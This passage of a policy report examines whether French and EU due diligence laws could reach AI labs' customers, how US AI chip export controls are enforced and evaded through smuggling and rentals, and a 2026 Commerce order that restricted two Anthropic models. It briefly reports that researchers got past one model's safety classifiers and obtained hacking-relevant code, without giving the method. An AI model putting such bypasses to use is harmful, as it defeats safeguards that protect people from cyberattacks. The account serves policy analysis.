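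The judges ruled against the company on 25 June 2026. They decided that the emissions "result" from the group's own activities, so the plan has to cover them. People extract oil to sell it, and buyers almost inevitably burn it. The company could measure these emissions, as it had published figures for them since 2016. It could also influence them by choosing which kinds of energy to invest in.

The order was modest. TotalEnergies has six months from formal delivery of the judgment to add its customers' emissions to its risk map and set out measures to address them. The judges refused the claimants' request to make the company cut production and drop new oil and gas projects, because parliament had left the choice of measures to companies. Judges may check that the measures in a plan are reasonable, concrete and suited to the risk, but may not write them. The court set no daily penalty, and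 the case returns to court on 21 January 2027.

TotalEnergies at first said it was satisfied with the ruling and would supplement its plan, according to Argus Media's *TotalEnergies ‘satisfied’ with French court ruling* (2026), but it appealed a month later. TotalEnergies (2026) argues that the law does not extend to clients, and that the ruling would make defence, aircraft and car companies answer for how people use their products. The order remains in force during the appeal, according to Debevoise's *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026).

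### Could the same reasoning reach customers of an AI lab?

Suppose a French AI company large enough for the law to apply sold its model to the police force in the earlier example, which ranked protest organisers and arrested 200 of them. The company's lawyers would say that a model differs from oil because nearly all oil is burned, while most customers never use a language model to hunt for dissidents.

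That difference is serious, but perhaps not decisive. A risk map deals with kinds of danger, so the claimants would not have to show that this particular police force was bound to misuse the model. They could argue that a company selling to interior ministries in countries that jail protesters should expect some of them to use the model to do so. The case would be easier if the harm came from errors made by the model the company trained, as in the earlier example of a model that misread medical records and led a contractor to stop people's disability benefits.

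An AI lab would find it harder than TotalEnergies to argue that it has no influence over how customers use its product. An oil company can't take back petrol it has sold, but a lab that hosts its own model can refuse a request or close an account. If the lab published the model's weights, it would lose that control. Claimants might then cite *Finch v Surrey County Council*, a British ruling that the Paris judges quoted. It held that an oil site's operators control the emissions from burning its oil, because without extraction there would be none. A developer similarly controls whether to publish its weights.

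Even if the claimants won, the judges could only order the company to include police customers in its risk map and add suitable measures. They could reject a plan that offered only staff training, but they could not order the company to drop the customer. Unlike the June 2026 order against Anthropic, the order would at least not affect anyone else's access.

A torture survivor seeking damages would have some advantages over the people who sued Cisco. She would not need a right to sue under international law, and she could win by showing that the company carelessly left an obvious risk out of its plan. But she would also have to show that a proper plan would have prevented her torture. No AI company controls a foreign police force the way Yves Rocher controlled the factory in Gebze. If the company had refused to serve the police, they might have bought a rival model and arrested her anyway.

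All of this depends on the appeal court upholding the TotalEnergies ruling. If the court decides that the law excludes customers' activities, claims about most misuse of AI models will probably fail.

### The EU directive, before and after the cuts

The EU adopted its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive in June 2024, drawing on the French law. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) cut it back before any company had to comply. The stated aims of the cuts were to reduce burdens on business and improve competitiveness.

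| | As adopted in 2024 | After the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million worldwide turnover | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion worldwide turnover |
| Non-EU companies covered | Over €450 million turnover in the EU | Over €1.5 billion turnover in the EU |
| Victims' right to damages | Common EU rules | Left to each member state |
| Fines | Upper limit of at least 5% of worldwide turnover | Upper limit of 3% |
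| First companies must comply | July 2027 | July 2029 |

Member states have until 26 July 2028 to write the directive into national law, according to EAPIL's *EU Adopts Directive Amending the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2026).

The directive is still stronger than the French law in one respect, because it requires every member state to have a supervisory authority that can investigate and fine companies. A fine of 3% of turnover would be €45 million even for the smallest company covered, while the six Yves Rocher workers received €48,000 between them. A company might well take such a fine more seriously than a payment of that size, but the fine would not go to the people it had harmed.

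Those people lost most from the amendment. The original directive would have given them a right to compensation in every member state, regardless of the law where the harm occurred. Now their right to compensation depends on where they sue. The Paris judges said in the *Yves Rocher* case that France may keep its own rules. In a member state without equivalent rules, a claimant will probably have to rely on ordinary negligence law, often that of the country where the harm happened.

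### What counts as the "chain of activities"

The directive requires companies to look for harm in their own operations, their subsidiaries, and the business partners in their "chain of activities". Article 3 defines this chain broadly on the supply side, where it includes partners who design, source, make or develop anything that goes into a product or service. For an AI lab, that should cover contractors abroad who label its training data and the factories that make its chips.

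The definition is much narrower on the customer side, where it covers only partners who distribute, transport or store a product for the company or on its behalf. A police force that uses a model does none of these things. Even a cloud company that resells access may fall outside the definition, because this part of it mentions products but not services. TotalEnergies is therefore right that the directive's chain of activities does not cover what customers do.

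Once a government has authorised the export of a controlled product, the product's distribution, transport and storage are also excluded from the chain that the company must examine. An exporter of surveillance technology covered by the EU's 2021 export regulation no longer has to examine who distributes it after an official has approved the sale, although these may be the sales that most need watching.

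Claimants might still try the argument that worked against TotalEnergies, that the harm comes from the company's own operations. It fits hosted AI fairly well, because the lab's own servers produce every answer. But no court has tested the argument under the directive, and judges may reject it because it would let claimants get around the EU's narrow definition of the customer side. France may also find it harder to keep a broader rule once the directive takes effect. Debevoise cautions that French courts can apply a stricter standard only as far as the directive's harmonisation rules allow.

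### Which AI labs would these laws cover?

| Company | French law | EU directive from July 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | No, too few employees | No, unless it grows past 5,000 employees |
| OpenAI | No, not a French company | Probably |
| Anthropic | No, not a French company | Probably |
| Google | No, not a French company | Yes |
| Microsoft | No, not a French company | Yes |

Mistral employs far fewer than 5,000 people, so neither law covers it, whatever its revenue. Headcount is a poor guide to the harm an AI company can do, since a few hundred engineers can build a model that millions of people use. A law meant for AI would work better with a threshold based on computing power, as in California's law, or on number of users.

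Whether the EU directive covers an American company depends only on its turnover in the EU, not on its headcount. According to the European Parliament's summary, the threshold is €1.5 billion in the year before the last financial year, so sales in about 2027 will determine which companies are covered at the start. Google and Microsoft each sell tens of billions of euros' worth of products and services in Europe every year. OpenAI and Anthropic were each earning at a rate of more than $10 billion a year by early 2026. A company with $10 billion in annual sales would need to make about a sixth of them in the EU to be covered, and that share falls as sales grow.

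The EU would be using these four companies' need to sell in Europe to influence how they treat people in countries such as Kenya or Indonesia. It would not be acting as their home state, which is the United States. The United States has no general due diligence law of this kind.

### Do these laws prevent harm or produce paperwork?

Companies change their vigilance plans under pressure. TotalEnergies left climate change out of its first plan. Campaigners wrote to complain in October 2018, and the company's next plan, five months later, included emissions from its own operations. Yves Rocher planned to include its subsidiaries in its plan from 2019.

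Changes in practice are harder to find. TotalEnergies expects its customers' emissions to rise from 342 million tonnes to about 400 million by 2030, and the court's order does not require it to lower that figure. Workers in Gebze kept losing their jobs after the parent company, Yves Rocher, drew up its action plan. In 2024 Yves Rocher sold its Turkish companies, and the claimants dropped their request for a better vigilance plan because it no longer controlled the factory. Many other companies were criticized for having no plan, or one too weak to prevent the risks it described, according to Verfassungsblog's *Corporate Duty of Vigilance in Climate Litigation* (2026).

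Unions are more positive. IndustriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, says the Yves Rocher judgment strengthens due diligence laws as a way of protecting workers. It has an interest in saying so, but court cases are also a biased sample, because they arise when prevention has failed. If a company had read its risk map and told a subsidiary not to interfere with the union, nobody would have sued. A fairer test would compare accidents and dismissals at the foreign subsidiaries of French companies just above and just below the size threshold, before and after 2017.

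The French law still depends on lawsuits for enforcement. Yves Rocher's case took four years from summons to judgment and TotalEnergies' took more than six, which is not much better than the English record. But under the law, claimants no longer need to prove that a parent company was closely involved in running its subsidiary, and a judge can act before the harm occurs.

For AI, the EU's supervisory authorities may matter more than either kind of lawsuit, because they won't have to wait for a victim to sue. They could ask a lab how it vets customers and how it responds to warnings. The directive also requires companies to keep their due diligence records for at least five years, while some usage logs are kept for only 30 days. But if the authorities interpret the chain of activities narrowly, their remit will cover chip factories and data labellers but not the police force. A government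 that wants to stop a particular sale before it happens needs a different kind of law, such as the export controls the United States has applied to AI chips since 2022.

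## How well have export controls on AI chips been enforced?

Since October 2022, companies have needed permission from the US government to send the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of those chips. Smugglers have still moved several hundred thousand of them into China, according to the best estimates. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also usually rent more of them in nearby countries without breaking American law.

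AI chips should be easier to control than most products because they are physical objects, a single one can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and very few factories can make them. A government that loses track of chips after a sale will probably struggle to follow what a foreign customer does with an AI model.

### How an American rule follows a chip abroad

American export rules cover the item itself, so they still apply after the first sale. A Malaysian company that lawfully buys a server full of Nvidia chips needs a licence to re-export it to China. It may also need one to transfer the server to another company in Malaysia.

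The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, bases its licence requirements partly on destination. Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country in Country Group D:5, which includes China and more than 20 countries in total, all under American arms embargoes. They also need one to send the chips to a company headquartered in any of those countries, wherever it takes delivery.

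Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, and many of the chips never pass through the United States. The foreign direct product rule covers them anyway. It applies American law to a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or of a factory that relies on American equipment. Hardly anyone can make an advanced chip without some of this technology, software or equipment.

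The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also keeps lists of foreign parties that sellers may not supply without a licence. According to its *Annual Report to Congress*, it added 142 names to the main one, the Entity List, in 2025. A listed company may try to buy through a subsidiary with a different name. In September 2025, BIS extended the list to any firm at least half owned by listed parties. After President Trump met President Xi, the White House suspended that change for a year, according to Shibolet's *Developments in Global Trade Controls*.

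Other rules depend on the end use. A seller who knows that a buyer will use an item for, say, a missile programme may need a licence even if the item is otherwise unrestricted. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter (see the next section).

BIS can add organizations to the Entity List for human rights reasons as well as military ones. In October 2019 it listed police authorities in Xinjiang and several Chinese surveillance companies over the repression of Muslim minorities. It could also list the police force in the earlier example, and American companies would then need permission to send it servers.

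### Why control of supply gives more leverage than a judgment

A court judgment usually comes years after the harm, and the winner still has to collect. The family in *Filártiga* never received the ten million dollars it was awarded. Under a licensing system, an exporter needs an official's approval before shipping any chips. BIS can also put pressure on a foreign company that has no property in the United States, because the company will want more chips in the future.

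BIS can act before anyone has proved a case. It put a hold on shipments from Super Micro, an American server maker, to one customer long before prosecutors charged anyone over them, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing.

This leverage lasts only while buyers have no good alternative. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reported that the Chinese company Huawei made about 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered roughly a million chips to China that year. The leverage also falls sharply once a chip is delivered, because the chip can run for years without its maker's help and BIS cannot switch it off.

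### How many chips have smugglers moved into China?

The most detailed estimate of chip smuggling comes from Epoch AI. Its central estimate is that smugglers had moved chips with the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

The researchers used two approaches. They started outside China by adding up the chips that indictments and press investigations described as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They then reduced this total to account for false or exaggerated claims and scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of diverted chips are detected but allowing for anything between 10% and 80%.

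Their second method estimated sales by dealers in China, where reselling the chips is legal and dealers advertise them. It multiplied the likely number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000). The two methods produced central estimates of 530,000 and 700,000.

The agreement is fairly close, but the evidence behind it is thin. Two cases, involving Super Micro and the Singaporean company Megaspeed, make up nearly nine-tenths of the reported total, and prosecutors had proved neither when the study came out in April 2026. The Megaspeed figure is especially doubtful because it relies on chips that Nvidia could not find in an audit but later said it had mostly located, though the model does allow for the possibility that Megaspeed smuggled nothing.

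Earlier estimates are similar in size. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 alone at 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The similarity of these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk's started from the CNAS number and Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS method for counting dealers.

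Trade statistics are a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Smugglers who lied on Malaysian export forms would produce such a gap. Differences in how the two countries classify goods might also produce one, though $3.2 billion is a lot to explain that way.

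Documents on individual shipments show much smaller numbers. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the investigative nonprofit C4ADS, traced 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. Chinese universities and research institutes also bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. These are minimum figures, because smugglers have good reason to keep their chips out of such records. The evidence for large-scale smuggling is now strong, but the total could easily be half or double the central estimate.

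### Who checks where the chips went?

In July 2026, BIS had 299 enforcement positions to cover the whole world and 25 officials stationed abroad. Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told a House committee in *FY27 BIS Budget* that these resources were "spread too thin". He asked Congress to raise the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, which would pay for 669 positions and 65 officials abroad.

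BIS staff visit some buyers to check whether they have the goods and are using them as promised. In the 2025 financial year, they completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, only 54 of them before the goods shipped.

In the 2024 financial year, BIS selected 174 of nearly 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a check after delivery, or about one in 10,000. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) emphasizes this proportion. The comparison is a little unfair to BIS because the total includes all goods, not just sensitive ones.

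The audit also found that 99 of the 642 checks BIS had approved over five years were still open in its records months or years later. Officers had never carried out 23 of those 99. In 13 other cases the results were unsatisfactory, but staff had not put the Chinese companies on the bureau's watch list. Managers learned about the backlog from the auditors.

Smugglers can also deceive inspectors. Gregory Allen, an analyst at CSIS, told a House committee in 2025, citing a press investigation, that smugglers who heard an inspection was coming had copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and put them on other machines.

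A chip that reported its own location would be harder to fake. Nvidia has built Fleet Intelligence to help find its chips, and *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) describes growing interest in such methods among American policymakers. BIS could use them to learn that a chip had left Malaysia, but would learn less about who was using a chip that had stayed there.

### Penalties and prosecutions

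BIS reports that civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Kessler said that by July 2026 its administrative penalties for the year were already double the 2025 figure. A single settlement with Applied Materials accounts for all of that increase.

| Case | Conduct | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence Design Systems, July 2025 | Exported chip design tools to listed Chinese parties | $95 million civil penalty |
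| Applied Materials, February 2026 | Exported chipmaking equipment to a listed party | $252 million civil penalty |
| Bosch, by July 2026 | Diversion of microelectronics and car software to a listed company | $36 million settlement |
| Super Micro executive and two others, March 2026 | Alleged conspiracy to send $2.5 billion of servers to China | Criminal charges, with up to 20 years in prison |
| Hao Global | Diversion of 1,776 H100 chips, which prosecutors believe reached China | Plea deal |

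None of the three corporate penalties was for smuggling AI chips. Most AI chip cases have been criminal prosecutions of individuals and small companies. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that four federal cases since 2025 show the same pattern of shell companies and false paperwork.

The Super Micro case is the largest. Prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the company and two other men of sending servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. The indictment says that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025. Epoch AI reads other passages as suggesting that at least half of the $2.5 billion of servers in the case did.

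If the charges are true, comparing server shipments with Thailand's data centre capacity could have revealed the problem. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, points out that a Bangkok firm reportedly received about $2.5 billion of these servers. Running them would have taken more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total.

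By October 2026, prosecutors had also charged Greg Lui with diverting more than $300 million worth of Nvidia servers to China, according to Hart's *Chip-Smuggling Indictment Highlights Nvidia's Supply Chain and Export Challenges* (2026).

BIS reported 65 criminal convictions in the 2025 financial year, but this total is a poor measure of how well chip controls are enforced because it includes convictions for sending guns to Mexico and aircraft parts to Venezuela.

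### Would a fine deter a smuggler?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 caps the civil penalty at twice the value of the transaction or a few hundred thousand dollars, whichever is higher. BIS called the $252 million penalty on Applied Materials the statutory maximum, which implies the shipments were worth $126 million.

Suppose a broker buys $100 million of servers and resells them in China for 50% more. The broker gains $50 million and risks a fine of at most $200 million, twice the transaction's value. The expected fine exceeds the gain only if the chance of paying it is above 25%. In general, the break-even chance is the resale premium (here 50%) divided by the fine as a multiple of the transaction's value (here 2).

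The result depends heavily on the premium. In Epoch AI's data, one broker resold $180 million of servers for $230 million, a 28% premium, and another resold $50 million of servers for $103 million, a 106% premium. BIS may also settle for less than the maximum penalty.

| Resale premium | Chance needed if the fine is twice the value | Chance needed if the fine equals the value |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 14% | 28% |
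| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 106% | 53% | Not enough even at 100% |

Epoch AI's central guess was that about 25% of diverted chips are discovered, which is almost exactly the rate at which fines would offset the 50% premium in the example. But that figure includes chips that only a journalist noticed. To collect a fine, BIS still has to identify the seller and prove the violation, and the seller may be a shell company in Malaysia with no money. If fines are the only penalty, smuggling at a 50% premium is therefore probably profitable.

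Criminal law adds to deterrence in two ways. First, a court can order offenders to give up their proceeds. If the broker would also lose the $50 million gain, a 20% chance of being caught would be enough to deter the broker, down from 25%. Second, an offender can go to prison for up to 20 years. A company can treat a fine as a business cost, but even a 5% chance of prison may be enough to deter an executive with a home in California.

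To convict someone of violating export controls, prosecutors have to prove that the offender broke the law wilfully, whereas the Bureau of Industry and Security can fine a company for an honest mistake. A dealer in Shenzhen has little reason to worry about prosecution or fines, since he breaks no Chinese law and the United States can't arrest him there.

The penalties should work best on established companies in the supply chain. A server maker that ignores warning signs earns only its ordinary profit on the sale, while the middlemen take the premium. If that profit is 10%, the maximum fine deters the company once the chance of paying it passes 5%. BIS can also bar people convicted of certain crimes from exporting, which could be worse than a fine for a company that sells worldwide. It did so 29 times in the 2025 financial year.

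### What Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He had long denied such smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia itself had followed the export rules.

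Many of the questions concerned Megaspeed, which reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Huang said Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025 after inspectors got the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to look inside some boxes. Grunewald reports that Nvidia found about 86,000 of the chips in an audit late that year but could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips.

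American officials suspect that Megaspeed sent some chips to China. Megaspeed denies it, and no court had ruled on the accusation by early December. Jensen Huang told the committee that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying to the public and to investors, and he replied, "It was not a lie" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

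Senators also asked about Huang's affair with a former Megaspeed executive, whom American officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. He said he had given her no sensitive information and did not believe she was an intelligence asset. Beijing called the espionage claims baseless, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

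*Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that President Trump has publicly supported Huang, but that lawmakers signalled their investigation was far from over. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear on 17 December.

Huang's account of the supply chain may matter more for policy than the scandal. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell those to data centres and cloud companies, so Nvidia may be two sales away from the chip's user. The shipbroker in *Begum v Maran* was in a similar position when it sold a tanker through a middleman.

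Huang said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. Export rules often depend on what a seller knew, but they define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true, and regulators can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids the facts. A seller therefore gains less from not investigating than a parent company might under English negligence law.

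### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company that cannot buy restricted chips may be able to rent them in Malaysia or Singapore and use them over the internet. BIS decided in 2009 that selling computing power in this way was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a note from the law firm Wiley. Megaspeed reportedly rented servers in Southeast Asia to the Chinese company Alibaba and others, which was generally legal. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably provide almost half of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies.

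The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close the gap with an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. The rule came out days after Huang resigned as chief executive over the affair, though the board reinstated him within two weeks. BIS did not consult the public first. It said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work.

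The main change is a new end-use control, which requires exporters to get a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into an overseas data centre that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, another D:5 country or Macau. Subsidiaries of such companies count too. If a data centre takes on these customers later, it needs a licence itself. BIS will judge applications case by case rather than ban these exports outright. Systems that recommend products or posts on shopping sites and social media are exempt.

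The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 is rated at about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres networked to work as one must combine their totals.

Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The United States can refuse to let a data centre in Malaysia buy the next generation of chips, though it could not send officials to close the data centre.

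The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS says present a higher risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, don't need this licence if the exporter meets reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore install chips in Malaysia without the licence a Malaysian competitor would need. The end-use control still applies, so the American company can't freely rent large amounts of that computing power to a Chinese customer.

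Finally, BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements on chips, or a lower status in the export control system. It may also put people and companies involved in evasion on the Entity List. These threats are meant to make host governments carry out inspections, which American officials can't do without their permission. A government that depends on both American chips and Chinese trade may find it hard to decide whether to comply.

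The rule will miss some rentals. A Chinese customer could use a front company in a third country, though BIS now expects data centres to investigate who owns or controls their customers. The customer could also rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites, which would be awkward for training one large model but would work well for running many copies of a finished one. The rule covers exports and transfers abroad, so it doesn't seem to apply to a Chinese company that rents chips in Texas. BIS will have to enforce the rule with the same 299 enforcement positions unless Congress grants its request for more.

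The same document formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system with different terms for different groups of countries, and would have controlled some model weights. BIS never enforced it. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, but took 18 months to replace it. Morrison Foerster notes that companies were unsure in the meantime whether parts of it still applied.

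### Do leaky controls still slow China down?

Supporters of the controls can point out that smuggled chips sell for perhaps 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price, so the same budget buys only half to two-thirds as many. Epoch AI's central estimate is that all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 provided about 3% of the world's AI computing power, roughly as much as the American lab xAI had at the time. If those chips provided a third of China's computing power, the country had less than a tenth of the world's total.

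Critics say the controls fail where it matters most, because a Chinese lab needs only enough chips for its own best model, even if the country as a whole has few. *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (Outlook India, 2026) reported that researchers have found signs that developers trained some Chinese models on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips.

Critics also say the controls have pushed China to make its own chips sooner. In 2025, Chinese companies supplied 41% of China's AI server market and Nvidia's share was 55%, down from about 95% in 2022, according to Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*.

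Those figures do show substitution, but American policy is only one possible cause, because Beijing has also been limiting imports. When Washington lifted its ban on one Nvidia chip, the H20, in July 2025, China restricted purchases of it. In November 2026, about 600,000 of the more powerful H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report cited in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026). Since China turns away chips it could legally buy, it would probably support its own chipmakers even without the American controls. The controls may have led it to do so earlier and with more money, but nobody has measured by how much.

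Changes in US policy make enforcement harder to assess. The US banned H20 sales to China in April 2025, allowed them again three months later, and permitted H200 sales in December. Chinese companies planning data centres had good reason to doubt that any particular American chip would stay available, which gave them a reason to buy Chinese chips even when a better American one was legal.

The controls have probably made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China, but they have not stopped a well-funded lab from getting the chips it wants. A partial limit may be worth having in a contest over who can train the largest models. It does little to prevent the kind of abuse in the earlier examples, because a police force would need very few chips to rank several thousand protesters. Chip controls also offer no remedy to the people the police arrest, since violators pay their penalties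 to the US government.

The police force might not need to buy or rent chips, since it could open an account with an American lab. BIS had long held that letting a foreigner use software on an American server was not an export, as long as the user could not download the software and received no controlled technology. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department used its export powers to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models.

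## What happened when the United States barred foreigners from two AI models?

On the evening of 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreigners, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce lifted the order 18 days later. It was the first time the United States had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

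This order got a company to act within an evening, while the lawsuits and due diligence laws in earlier sections took years. But it relied on a doubtful reading of export law that no court has ruled on, and it was meant to protect American security, not people abroad whom a model might harm.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the version for general use, had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

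Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the order came after a 24-hour scramble, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

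The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time. It required a licence to export either model to any country, or to provide it to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times (2026). That term covers anyone who is not an American citizen or lawful permanent resident, so it included some of Anthropic's own staff in the United States. Lutnick also threatened criminal charges if the company disobeyed, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

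The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, but officials knew exactly who would be using it.

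Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests. The company made four commitments to the government:

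- Officials will get earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before release.
- Anthropic will quickly report significant bypasses and patterns of misuse.
- It will dedicate staff and computing power to joint security research.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary security standard.

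At first, Mythos 5 became available again only to the approved American organisations. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners, including foreign ones. Officials therefore seem to have kept some say over who could use the model abroad, even after the licence requirement ended.

### Two accounts of the danger

The government's account comes largely from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. As Rozenshtein summarises it, a trusted partner of both sides showed officials that users could get past Fable 5's safeguards and obtain something close to a working cyber weapon. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) attributes the charge of "recklessness" to a senior official.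 Lutnick's letter gave a related reason, officials' fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Anthropic replied on the day of the order that the demonstration had found only a few minor software flaws, all already known. It said the government had given it no written details of the concern. In later tests, Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit one of them, but so did every other model the company tried. The company believed the bypass had not unlocked any of the unusual hacking ability that led it to restrict Mythos 5.

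Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing the problem down. But one of its claims would have been easy for the government to deny. Anthropic said that testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If this is true, the department's own experts thought well of safeguards that Lutnick had judged inadequate. He could still have been right, because strong safeguards can have a dangerous gap.

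### The letter and its legal grounds

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can tell a single company in confidence that it now needs a licence for certain exports. BIS can send this notice, known as an "is informed" letter, without consulting the public first. It has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before issuing a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letter to Anthropic used the same procedure but applied to every foreigner.

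Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examined. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is Section 744.22 of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries.

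Both grounds cover exports of controlled items. To rely on either, Commerce needed to show that the models were controlled items and that letting a foreigner use one counted as exporting it.

### Is a model "technology"?

The export regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, such as a blueprint for a missile part. A model's weights fit this definition fairly well, and Rozenshtein regards them as the easiest part of a model to control under existing law. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have put some weights on the control list, but Morrison Foerster notes that BIS deleted that entry in November 2026.

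The June letter went further by controlling the models themselves, which Mayer Brown believes Commerce had never done before. It did not say what other item the models were required for. The government would probably do best to name hacking tools, since the regulations already cover some equipment and software for cyberattacks. Anthropic could then ask how Fable 5 could be "required" for work that several weaker models did equally well.

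### Is a reply to a prompt a "release"?

If a model does count as technology, a company can export it by sending it out of the country or by releasing it to a foreigner inside the United States. The law treats such a release as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. For example, an American engineer who shows controlled chip designs to an Indian colleague on a work visa in Texas has exported them to India.

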